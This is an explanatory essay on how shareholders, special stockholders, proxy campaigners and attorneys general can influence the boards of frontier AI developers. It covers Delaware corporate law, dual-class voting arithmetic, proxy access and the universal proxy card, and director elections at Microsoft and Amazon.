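# How outsiders can influence the boards of frontier AI developers

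## How a company's board is chosen and who can change it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models of the day. Like other corporations, it has a board of directors, a small group that can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also oversee decisions about whether to release, delay or stop building a dangerous model. People outside management cannot make those decisions, but some can help choose the directors, remove them, or hold them to their legal duties. Their influence depends mostly on who holds the votes and on the terms of the company's founding documents.

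### What a board can do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporate statute is the usual reference point. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, executives manage the business. The board oversees long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to the state's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*.

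Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three directors on a board of nine can bind the company if only five attend. A board can also delegate its powers to a committee. The resolution or bylaw behind the committee determines its authority, which can range from giving advice to exercising nearly all of the board's powers. A "safety committee" may therefore have the power to block a release or only to review reports.

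The board can halt a release under its general power over the business, but this power matters little unless directors know about the danger and are willing to act. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* lets any director examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. But the law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The state's guide says directors should read such material critically, but a director who trusts management's account of a model's risks probably faces little legal risk.

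It is harder to legislate for willingness to intervene than for the right to do so. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes the legal right to intervene from actually intervening, and quotes the nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill on how hard it is to judge a company's governance when so little of it has to be public.

### Electing and removing directors

A corporation's charter (formally, its certificate of incorporation) and bylaws determine who elects and removes directors. The charter is the founding document, which the company files with the state. It sets out the classes of stock and the votes each class carries. The bylaws are internal rules on matters such as the number of directors and the conduct of meetings, and under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* they may not contradict the charter. Shareholders always keep the power to amend the bylaws, even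 where the board has it too. Changing the charter generally requires both board approval and a shareholder vote, so founders who want a lasting arrangement put it in the charter.

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share unless the charter provides otherwise. Few attend, and most vote by proxy, which means authorizing someone else to cast their vote. If 13 months pass without an annual meeting, any shareholder can ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to order one. Between annual meetings, shareholders may have no chance to vote on directors, since only the board or someone authorized by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting.

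Under Delaware's default rule, plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win. A single vote is therefore enough to elect an unopposed candidate, even if every other shareholder withholds support. Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling shareholder, instead use majority voting, under which an unopposed candidate needs more votes for than against.

Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, but directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the Court of Chancery applied that rule and struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board.

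A staggered board is harder for shareholders to replace. Only some of its directors, usually a third, stand for election each year, and unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, which roughly means serious misconduct. If a board has nine directors in three groups, challengers who win every seat up for election at one annual meeting hold only three of the nine, and they must win again a year later to get a majority. The sitting directors also usually fill any vacancy themselves.

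### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Shareholders' voting power is often not proportional to the money they have invested. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company's charter give a class of stock full, limited or no voting rights. A company has dual-class stock when one class carries more votes per share than another, commonly ten times as many.

Suppose one holder owns a fraction *b* of all the shares, all of it in ten-vote stock, and everyone else has one vote per share. The holder casts 10*b* votes for every 1 − *b* that the others cast. The total is 1 + 9*b*, so the holder's part of the vote is

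10*b* / (1 + 9*b*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the founder holds a majority of the votes by owning more than 1/11 of all shares, or about 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 shares. A founder with 91 of them has 910 votes and the public has 909, so the founder wins even if every public shareholder votes the other way. With 90 shares, the founder would have 900 votes against the public's 910 and could be outvoted.

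With *k* votes per share instead of ten, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). Twenty-vote stock, which Lyft and Pinterest used when they went public, lowers the threshold to about 4.8%. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that American exchanges set no limit on the ratio. A company can go further by selling non-voting shares to the public.

Mark Zuckerberg had only 13.6% of the equity in Meta, Facebook's owner, but a Delaware judge, Laster (2024), described him in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* as having hard majority control. If all his shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, he would have about 61% of the votes. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, also have extra votes. At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, Texas law reinforces the founder's control.

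A listed company is a controlled company if one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, and the exchanges exempt it from some of their rules on board independence. For an outsider, the exemption matters less than the vote count, because a rival candidate would lose even with the support of every other shareholder. A holder can also have effective control with well under half the votes, because many shareholders don't vote and the rest rarely agree. A speaker on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put the threshold for effective control at around 30% in a company with a single class of shares.

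Supporters of dual-class stock argue that it lets a gifted founder lead without interference. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that a controller with a small stake lacks the usual reasons to be careful, because nobody can replace that person and other people bear most of the financial cost of a bad decision. Their argument is about investors' money and applies only partly to safety. A controller who takes model risks seriously can hold back a release that other shareholders want, but if the controller doesn't take those risks seriously, the other shareholders can't force a change by voting.

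### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

Directors owe legal duties of loyalty and care, known as fiduciary duties. Loyalty means putting the company and its shareholders ahead of oneself, and care means making decisions on adequate information. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors do not owe these duties to the public. Will (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, said in the speech *Back to Basics* that employees, customers and the environment can be "a means, but not an end," because a board that could justify any decision by pointing to some competing interest would be accountable to no one.

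A shareholder tried to get around this in the Meta case. The shareholder argued that most shareholders are diversified, so their wealth depends on the whole economy, and that directors, who owe duties to shareholders, therefore must not increase the company's profits by harming the economy. If the argument had succeeded, many harms to outsiders would have become breaches of duty. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that particular company, but added that a company's planners could adopt the wider duty in its charter.

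An ordinary board can still be cautious. Directors who delay a dangerous model can say, usually with good reason, that a disaster would ruin the company. A court would rarely second-guess them, because under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who were informed, free of conflicts and acting in good faith, even if the decision turned out badly. Directors who meet the same conditions are also protected if they release a model too early.

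When shareholders do sue directors, they commonly bring a derivative suit, which Palm and Kearney (1997), in *The Basics of Directors' Duties in Delaware*, describe as a claim that a shareholder asserts on the corporation's behalf. The obstacles are considerable:

- On the duty of care, the plaintiff typically has to show gross negligence, and a charter may excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions altogether.
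- A claim that directors failed to oversee the company is harder still. Will quotes a 1996 ruling that called it the "most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, though Will also complains that such claims have since grown too broad.
- Evidence is limited. A shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received, which would include a safety committee's. Getting much beyond those formal records generally takes a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence.

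Regulation can make oversight claims somewhat stronger. Directors' duty of loyalty includes a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law, so a statute on model safety would give them specific requirements to monitor. Where no such law exists, they have wide discretion.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The public cannot enforce this requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors expressly owe no duty to those other people. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the directors' duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest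 do not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong, so the usual charter protection against damages still covers them.

Only shareholders can sue over how the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against other interests. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion of stock before listing and $2 million after. The main practical effect of PBC status is that a board can put safety ahead of profit without having to argue that doing so is profitable. The board is not required to weigh the two as a worried outsider would.

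A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors are elected by its voting members if it has any, and otherwise the board often chooses its own successors. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the organization and its charitable purpose, and courts generally hold them to the corporate standard, which is looser than the one for trustees. Because there are no owners to enforce these duties, state attorneys general do. In most states, according to their national association, NAAG (2021), only the attorney general has the power and standing to pursue a charity's directors for breach of duty.

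### Four routes for outsiders

An outsider can try to win votes in an election, pass a proposal, hold special stock that elects directors, or press for the enforcement of charity law.

Outsiders can win board seats by vote where nobody already has a majority. Shareholders can run a proxy contest, a campaign to elect their own candidates against the board's, and voters can choose candidates from both sides on a universal proxy card. Separate rules govern the repayment of a challenger's costs and proxy access, which puts qualifying shareholders' candidates in the company's own voting materials. A few charters help minority shareholders through cumulative voting, which lets them cast all their votes for one candidate. Under that system, a little over a tenth of the votes guarantees one director when nine seats are open. One director can ask questions and inspect records but cannot stop a model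 release alone.

**Shareholder proposals**, resolutions that a shareholder puts to a shareholder vote, are usually advisory because the law leaves management to the board. The main exception is a proposal to amend the bylaws. Under Delaware law, the board cannot repeal a bylaw adopted by shareholders that sets the vote directors need for election. A shareholder majority could therefore impose majority voting on an unwilling board, though a bylaw cannot override the charter.

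**Special stock** lets its holder elect directors without a campaign. In Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, the law professor Michael Dorff described three ways OpenAI's nonprofit could keep control of a planned for-profit company: a majority of ordinary shares, shares with extra votes, or a class of stock with the right to elect most of the board. Dorff preferred the last because issuing new shares can erode an ordinary majority but not a right to elect directors. According to Bebchuk and Kastiel, the family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70% of its board this way with under 11% of the equity. Between elections, Delaware law allows only holders of the special class to remove its directors without cause, and by default the directors elected by that class fill any vacancies among themselves.

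The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, now appoints and removes all of the for-profit company's directors. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of seven directors. Both hold these powers through stock that investors cannot buy. To gain such powers, an outsider has to negotiate for them when a company is being founded or restructured, or be chosen by the people who negotiated them.

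**Charity law** reaches a for-profit company only through a charity that controls it or has a claim on its assets. Where there is such a charity, the attorney general has broad powers. Section 12598 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Attorneys general tend to have the most leverage when charitable assets pass into private hands. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* describes them overseeing such conversions in health care, typically the sale of a nonprofit hospital. Their interest can extend to small points of board procedure. In a 2026 case in the Delaware courts, the attorney general accepted the election of a foundation's only director but disputed its effective date.

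However, an attorney general enforces a charity's own purpose, which may be narrower than the public good. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody points out that a charity serves the beneficiaries chosen by its creators, funders and board, who are often not the general public. The wording of an AI nonprofit's mission therefore limits what the state can demand of its directors. Members of the public who think the directors have failed can usually only complain to the attorney general, who does not have to act.

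## Rules for putting rival candidates on the ballot and repaying their costs

Where nobody holds a majority of the votes, shareholders can replace directors at an annual meeting. The company pays for the board's campaign, including lawyers, mailings and advertising, while challengers pay for their own. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court described the usual practice as repaying challengers only if they replace at least a majority of the board. The board decides whether to repay, so challengers who win a majority can approve their own claim, but those who win one or two seats have to ask the directors they campaigned against.

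Challengers also bear the whole cost of a campaign but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a challenger owns a fraction *s* of the company, has a probability *p* of winning, and would raise the company's value by *V* if it won. The campaign costs *C*. It pays only if

*psV* > *C*.

Suppose a challenger holds 0.2% of the shares (*s*) and has a 40% chance (*p*) of winning a campaign that costs $10 million (*C*), and that winning could bring a total gain of $10 billion (*V*). The challenger's expected gain is $8 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't run the campaign. If the company repays winners, the campaign is worth running when *psV* > (1 − *p*)*C*. The expected cost is then $6 million, so the challenger meets this condition.

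The financial case for a campaign looks weaker when the campaigner wants a frontier AI developer to be more careful. Much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who own no shares, so *V* may be small or even negative. Repaying the campaigner's costs would reduce their loss but might not remove it.

### The repayment bylaw at CA

In March 2008 the pension plan of AFSCME, a union of American public employees, proposed a bylaw at CA, a software company in which it owned shares. All twelve of CA's directors stood for election every year, and the bylaw would make the company repay the reasonable campaign expenses of any shareholder who won at least one seat. It would apply only if fewer than half the seats were contested, so that it would not finance takeovers, and the repayment could not exceed what CA had spent on its own campaign.

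CA wanted to leave the proposal out of its voting materials and asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, not to object. Each side's lawyers sent the SEC an opinion on Delaware law, and the opinions conflicted. The SEC therefore asked the Delaware Supreme Court, for the first time, to settle two questions: whether shareholders could adopt this bylaw without the board's consent, and whether the bylaw would make CA break Delaware law. The court answered yes to both within three weeks. AFSCME lost the case because of the second answer.

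The first question depended on where shareholders' power to amend the bylaws ends and the board's power to manage the business begins. CA argued that any limit on directors' power belongs in the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that almost every bylaw limits directors in some way, so CA's argument would abolish the shareholders' power. The court held that bylaws may regulate how a board makes decisions but should not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw can be procedural even if it costs the company money. For example, a bylaw requiring directors to meet at headquarters would oblige the company to pay for their travel. AFSCME's bylaw concerned the process of electing directors, in which shareholders have a legitimate interest.

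The judges declined to draw a general line between bylaws that set procedure and bylaws that make business decisions, but the distinction gives some idea of what shareholders could impose on an AI developer. A bylaw requiring the board to receive a report on a model's dangers before it votes on a release looks like procedure. A court would probably strike down a bylaw that forbids releasing models above some level of risk, because that looks like a business decision.

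On the second question, the judges looked for any situation in which obeying the bylaw would force directors to breach their fiduciary duties, and they found one. A group linked to a competitor might win a few seats to pass on the company's secrets, and directors might then have a duty to refuse to repay its costs. The bylaw let them decide which expenses were reasonable but not whether to pay at all. Delaware courts had already struck down contracts in which directors bound themselves in this way, and the judges thought it made no difference that shareholders were now imposing the limit. AFSCME answered that the bylaw took the whole subject away from the board, so no duty remained to be breached, but the judges called this argument "more semantical than substantive."

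The judges acknowledged that in an ordinary lawsuit they would have presumed the bylaw valid and waited for real facts. But because the SEC had asked about the bylaw in the abstract, a single hypothetical abuse was enough for them to find it invalid.

The opinion also restates an older rule that a board may repay challengers when a contest concerns policy rather than personnel or management. There is a good argument that a campaign over whether directors should review dangerous models concerns policy, although its immediate aim is to replace directors.

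### Delaware's two permissive statutes

After the court's decision, AFSCME's supporters could seek a charter amendment, which requires the board's agreement, or ask the legislature to change the law. In 2009 the legislature added two sections to Delaware's corporation law.

Section 113 of the Delaware Code, *Proxy expense reimbursement* (2020), allows a company's bylaws to provide for repaying a shareholder's campaign expenses and to tie the amount to the votes the shareholder's candidates receive. A company could therefore repay part of the costs of a challenger who lost with 40% support, which goes well beyond what AFSCME had asked for. Such a bylaw cannot cover an election whose record date, the date that determines who can vote, came before the bylaw was adopted. This means challengers cannot pass a repayment bylaw and collect under it at the same meeting.

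Section 112 of the Delaware Code, *Access to proxy solicitation materials* (2023), lets companies adopt bylaws on proxy access, which puts a challenger's candidates in the company's own proxy materials so that the challenger does not need a separate mailing. These bylaws may require a minimum stake and holding period, exclude shareholders who are buying up large blocks of stock, or make nominators cover losses from false statements.

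Neither section requires a company to do anything. Repayment bylaws remain rare. Access bylaws spread only after a federal attempt to require access everywhere had failed.

### The federal rule and why a court struck it down

On August 25, 2010, the SEC's commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to make most public companies list shareholders' board candidates on the company ballot, the law firm Benesch reported in *SEC Enacts Amendments Facilitating Shareholder Nominations for Director* (2010). Under Rule 14a-11, a shareholder or group that had held 3% of the voting stock for three years could nominate candidates for one seat or 25% of the board, whichever was greater. On a board of twelve, that meant three candidates. The nominating shareholders also had to declare that they were not seeking control, according to Mondaq (2010).

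Shareholders already had a right under state law to nominate directors at shareholder meetings. The SEC argued in *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2010) that this right was worth little, because nearly all shareholders vote in advance on the proxy card the company sends out. Majority voting did not solve the problem, because it lets shareholders reject the board's candidates but not nominate their own.

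Business groups wanted each company's shareholders to decide whether to allow proxy access at all. The SEC objected that boards could obstruct a vote on the question or repeal a bylaw that shareholders had passed. It added that "[n]o provision of the Federal securities laws can be waived by referendum," because federal voting protections belong to each shareholder individually and a majority cannot give them up for everyone.

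The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. In July 2011 a federal appeals court vacated the rule in the D.C. Circuit's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011). The SEC must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the judges found its economic analysis "arbitrary and capricious". Extracts from the opinion in CCBJ's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Proxy Access Rules* set out the faults:

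- The SEC suggested that boards might choose not to fight shareholders' candidates, but had no evidence that boards ever show such restraint. It also made no estimate of what fighting would cost, although figures from earlier contests were available.
- It relied on two studies that the judges thought unpersuasive and dismissed others with the opposite result. One of those reported that companies trailed their peers by 19 to 40% in the two years after challengers won seats.
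- It blamed the rule's costs on shareholders' existing rights under state law but credited the benefits to the rule.
- It did not deal properly with the worry that union and government pension funds would use the rule to win concessions unrelated to the share price.

The judges were right about the SEC's inconsistent accounting but perhaps too hard on its forecasts, since nobody had seen a national access rule in operation. The ruling was about the SEC's reasoning and did not establish that mandatory access is unlawful, so the SEC could have tried again with better analysis. It did not appeal, as Proxy Monitor notes in *Proxy Access*, and instead put a companion change into effect.

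### Access one company at a time

The companion change, which the SEC's *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2011) brought into force, let shareholders propose access bylaws at their own companies. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would end this option if adopted. North Dakota had already required access for companies incorporated there, with a threshold of 5% held for two years. Even so, only about 13 companies had adopted access before 2015, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is Proxy Access Inevitable?* (2015).

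Then New York City's comptroller, Scott Stringer, who oversaw the city's pension funds, began filing access proposals at more than 70 companies a year. Most of the companies negotiated. By the end of 2019, 76% of S&P 500 companies had access bylaws, up from less than 1% in 2014, according to *Proxy Access* (Gregory, Grapsas and Holland, 2020).

Proxy access terms vary little between companies. Of the 644 companies in Gregory and colleagues' survey, 638 required a 3% stake, almost always held for three years, and 602 let at most 20 shareholders combine their holdings. Three quarters capped shareholders' candidates at two or 20% of the board, whichever was greater. Nominators typically had to promise that they didn't want to influence control of the company and wouldn't run a separate campaign with their own voting card. At 71% of the companies, a candidate who did badly in the vote could not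 be nominated through proxy access again for a time, usually two years. At 77%, the company could drop a proxy access candidate if someone else nominated a rival by the ordinary route.

Gregory and colleagues found just two attempts to use any of these bylaws by the end of 2019, only one of which produced a new director. In 2016 the investor Mario Gabelli's funds nominated a candidate at National Fuel Gas. Gabelli had been pressing the company to spin off some of its assets, and it rejected the nomination because it took this as proof that the funds wanted to influence control of the company. The candidate withdrew. In 2019 a co-founder of The Joint Corp., a much smaller company, nominated a hedge fund manager with the board's support, and the nominee won more than 99% of the vote.

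Microsoft adopted proxy access in 2015 and Amazon in 2016, both on the standard terms, which let a group of up to 20 shareholders nominate directors if together they hold 3% of the company's shares and each has held its shares for three years. When Microsoft's market value first passed $3 trillion in January 2024, a 3% stake was worth $90 billion, or an average of $4.5 billion for each member of a group of 20.

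No safety campaigner would buy a stake like that. Realistically, campaigners would have to recruit institutions that already own the shares, and the main obstacle is the cap of 20 shareholders per group. Twenty pension funds with 0.1% each would reach only 2%. Shareholders have often asked companies to loosen such terms, but none of the 24 proposals that went to a vote in 2019 passed, and average support was 29%. The largest index fund managers could qualify on their own, but they buy whole markets and do not run candidates. Hedge funds do, but they seldom hold a stock for three years beforehand.

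At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, an access bylaw would make little difference because the founders have enough votes to defeat any candidate they dislike. At Anthropic, shareholders' candidates could not compete for the four of seven board seats that belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At any newly listed company, investors who bought in the public offering would have to wait out the standard three-year holding period before they could nominate anyone.

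A group that qualifies for proxy access doesn't have to pay for a separate proxy statement and card, but JD Supra's *Proxy Access* points out that it may still have to pay to persuade other shareholders.

### The universal proxy card

Most challengers nominate candidates under the company's ordinary bylaws and send out their own materials. Until 2022, the company and the challenger sent shareholders separate proxy cards. A later card cancels an earlier one, so shareholders who voted by proxy generally had to pick one side's card, while those who attended in person could mix candidates from both.

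In 2015, the hedge fund Trian asked the chemical company DuPont to list both sides' candidates on one proxy card. DuPont refused, arguing that the voting infrastructure was not ready and that the change might confuse small investors, and the board's candidates won every seat. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Universal Proxy In Contested Elections* says a shared card might have changed the result. But DuPont's chief executive resigned soon afterward, when the company missed earnings targets, and the company later agreed to a merger.

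Since September 2022, the SEC's Rule 14a-19 has required both sides in a contested board election to list all the candidates. The rule sets no minimum stake or holding period, which makes it far easier to use than proxy access, but challengers must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. They can save on postage by mailing a short notice and posting the full documents online, but they still pay for their own campaign.

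Some expected the universal proxy card to put many more challengers on boards. Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy Contests* (2025) compared contests at large and mid-sized American companies before and after the card rules took effect. Of 76 late-stage campaigns between January 2018 and August 2025, 56 went to a vote.

| Result of contests that went to a vote | Before the card (31 votes) | With the card (25 votes) |
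|---|---|---|
| Board's candidates won every seat | 61% | 52% |
| Challengers won at least one seat | 39% | 48% |
| Challengers won exactly one seat | 10% | 24% |
| Average seats won per contest | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Since the universal proxy card was introduced, challengers have won board seats slightly more often, but they win fewer seats each time. The card lets a shareholder who is mildly unhappy replace the weakest director and keep the rest. Half of campaigns for control of a board used to succeed. Under the card, all have failed except two successive fights at the medical device maker Masimo.

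Single-seat wins rose only from about three contests to six, and challengers may have targeted different kinds of companies in the two periods. Sidley also advises companies facing such campaigns, and uses the results to suggest that boards have less to fear from a vote. Even so, the pattern makes sense. It suits a safety campaigner better than a corporate raider, because someone who wants a single director with technical knowledge to read the safety committee's papers does not need a majority.

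Few contests reach a vote. In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Saffari (2026) counted six that did among the 98 campaigns that ended in the 2026 season. Challengers gained 58 seats, 57 of them through settlements. Governance Intelligence reported similar figures from the data firm Diligent, which used a slightly different count and found that 84 of 85 seats were settled. Challengers usually gain something. Georgeson (2025), a firm that solicits proxies for companies, found that activists won 106 of the 141 seats they sought in the 2025 season.

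Boards settle with challengers because they can guess how a vote would go, so election rules matter even when no vote is held. A board has little reason to offer a seat to a challenger whom the large investors would not support.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known example of a small shareholder beating a very large company predates the universal card. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a newly founded hedge fund, announced a campaign against the board of the oil company ExxonMobil. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth about $40 million. To use a standard access bylaw, it would have needed 150 times as much stock, held for three years.

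Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates for Exxon's twelve-member board. It argued that the company had earned poor returns, that its independent directors lacked experience in energy, and that it had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. Large pension funds, including the California teachers' fund CalSTRS, supported the campaign early. In the months before the vote, Exxon added directors of its own choosing, including the activist investor Jeffrey Ubben. In May 2021 the largest index fund managers backed some of the challengers, and three of the four won seats.

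Engine No. 1 expected to spend about $30 million but reportedly spent about $12.5 million. Exxon expected to spend $35 million more than in a normal year. Even at the lower figure, the campaign would have had to raise Exxon's share price by about 31% for Engine No. 1 to recover its costs from its stake alone. An investor interested only in the return on those shares would probably not have tried. A safety campaign against Microsoft or Amazon would likewise need backers who wanted something besides a profit on their stock.

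The new directors' effect on Exxon is hard to judge. In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from the fuel it sells. In October 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion. A few months later it sued two investors to keep a climate proposal off its ballot. The share price rose by more than 80% between the vote and the end of 2022, but oil prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the increase is weak evidence of the board's effect.

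Three directors out of twelve could not have changed Exxon's strategy alone. They had a duty to serve the company and no obligation to oppose oil production. Anyone hoping to elect a safety-minded director to an AI developer's board can likewise expect the board to ask better questions and perhaps set a new target, while the company keeps building its main product.

### Does access help, and whom?

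Researchers have mostly asked whether access raises share prices. Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian's *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?* examines how share prices moved on October 4, 2010, when the SEC unexpectedly suspended its new rule because of the Business Roundtable's lawsuit. Companies with more institutional owners, especially activist ones, fell relative to others that day. Shareholders at these companies were the most likely to use access, so this is what would be expected if investors valued it. Something similar happened when the court struck the rule down.

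Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos studied the later bylaws and found that when New York City's comptroller announced proposals at 75 companies in November 2014, those companies gained about half a percent in value on average. However, Akyol, Lim and Verwijmeren found that share prices reacted negatively to earlier steps toward a federal rule.

The first two designs are more convincing than the study that found poor returns after challengers won seats, because companies that attract challengers are often already in trouble. But those two designs measure traders' expectations over a day or so, and the traders could not have known that shareholders would rarely use proxy access. These studies also don't show whether boards subject to proxy access oversee risk any better.

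The main objection to access, which troubled the appeals court, is that a shareholder with a narrow interest could use it at everyone else's expense. A union fund, for example, might threaten to run a candidate unless the company improved its members' benefits. The SEC had replied that only large, long-term holders would qualify, that nominators would have to disclose their interests, and that other shareholders would still have to vote for the candidate. The judges thought these safeguards didn't solve the problem, because a company spends money fighting even a hopeless candidate and may make concessions to avoid the fight.

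When boards concede nearly every new seat through a settlement, most shareholders never get to vote on the person who fills it. But boards rarely give seats to people their big investors would reject, and a union fund with a private grievance would have trouble finding allies who own 3% of a large company.

A campaigner who wants AI models released more slowly, at some cost to profits, is exactly what the court meant by a narrow interest. The campaigner can answer that a serious accident would also hurt shareholders, which is often true, and that one director cannot force a delay. Neither answer will satisfy investors who think the risks are exaggerated, and those investors can vote under these rules.

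A more practical worry, raised in the *CA* case, is that a competitor might use a board seat to learn a company's secrets, and frontier AI developers have many valuable ones. Standard access bylaws partly address this by typically letting companies refuse a candidate who has been an officer or director of a competitor in the past three years. At an AI developer, that rule would also exclude some of the people best able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

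## Microsoft and Amazon: majority voting where no one holds control

At Microsoft and Amazon, ordinary shareholders could in principle replace the whole board at one meeting. Each company has a single class of stock with one vote per share, and every director stands for election every year, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) and Amazon's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026). Holders of 15% of Microsoft's shares, or 25% of Amazon's, can call a special meeting instead of waiting for the annual one, although 15% of Microsoft is $450 billion of stock at a $3 trillion valuation.

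Nobody ran against the board's candidates at either company's latest annual meeting. Dissatisfied shareholders could therefore only vote against the candidates, and the election rule determines what such a vote can achieve.

### Voting out an unopposed director

Under plurality voting, shareholders can only vote for an unopposed candidate or withhold their vote, and withholding has no legal effect. Under majority voting, they can vote against the candidate, and those votes count. Microsoft counts neither abstentions nor the shares of small investors who gave their brokers no instructions (Microsoft, 2025).

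Suppose a sitting director runs unopposed and 100 million shares vote, 30 million for and 70 million against (or withheld).

| Election rule | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | The director wins | The director serves a full term |
| Plurality voting with a resignation policy | The director wins | The director offers to resign, and the board decides whether to accept |
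| Majority voting | The director loses | The director stays until replaced, and the board usually decides whether to accept a resignation |

Under American corporate law, an incumbent director who loses an election stays on the board so that the seat isn't left empty. Amazon's directors serve until the next annual meeting or until a successor has won election and qualified (Amazon, 2026). If there is no successor, the defeated director remains in office with full powers. A newcomer who loses does not join the board.

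Companies deal with these holdover directors through resignation policies. Delaware law lets directors sign in advance an irrevocable resignation that takes effect if they lose, but under the usual policy the board must also accept it. The other directors can refuse if they think the company needs the person, and if they accept, they normally choose the replacement. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose law allows bylaws that end a defeated director's term within 90 days, but there too the board can fill the seat.

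Courts give boards wide discretion to keep directors who fail to win a majority. Axcelis, a maker of chip equipment, used plurality voting with a resignation policy. In 2008 three of its directors failed to win majorities. All three offered to resign, but the board kept them. A pension fund that owned shares asked to see the board's records of the decision, and the company refused. In 2010 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the fund had not shown a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing.

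Microsoft and Amazon both switch from majority to plurality voting when there are more candidates than seats. If three candidates for one seat receive 40, 35 and 25 million votes, nobody has a majority, and a strict majority rule would leave the old director in place. Under plurality voting, the candidate with 40 million votes wins the seat.

### How often directors lose

Directors almost never lose uncontested elections, even under majority voting. *Does Majority Voting Improve Board Accountability?* (Choi, Fisch, Kahan and colleagues, 2016) examined uncontested elections between 2007 and 2013. At companies with majority voting, only a handful of more than 20,000 candidates failed to win a majority. Candidates fell short more often at companies with plurality voting, where falling short had no legal effect. Even the few who fell short under majority voting were unlikely to have to leave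 the board.

One explanation is that majority voting works as a deterrent, so directors give way to shareholders before they lose a vote. But Choi and colleagues also found some support for three other explanations: the companies that adopted the rule early were already responsive to shareholders, companies campaign harder for votes when a director could be removed, and shareholders are then less willing to vote against one. Among companies that adopted the rule later, often under pressure, boards did seem to become more responsive.

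Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2015), in *Does the Director Election System Matter?*, found a clearer benefit. They compared companies where shareholder proposals for majority voting narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, which is close to random assignment. Passing a proposal raised the share price by about 1.5%. After adopting majority voting, companies also carried out more of the shareholder proposals that had won majority support. Ertimur and colleagues concluded that shareholders use director elections mainly to obtain specific governance changes, and seldom to remove a particular director.

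A safety campaigner could use the same leverage without defeating any director. If a third of shareholders voted against the directors responsible for overseeing AI risk, the board would probably want to know why. No recent board election at Microsoft or Amazon has come close to that level of opposition.

### The latest elections

At Microsoft's meeting on December 5, 2025, shareholders elected all twelve board candidates, each with between 91.5% and 99.7% of the votes. Satya Nadella, the chief executive and board chair, received 93.5%. Hugh Johnston, chair of the audit committee, received the lowest share, but he would have lost only if shareholders had cast almost six times as many votes against him.

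Microsoft will hold its next meeting on December 8, 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* (2026). Johnston and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman are leaving the board, and its new candidate is John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026). Emma Walmsley is also leaving. She and Hoffman each had more than 99% support, so Johnston's exit does not show a delayed response to the vote.

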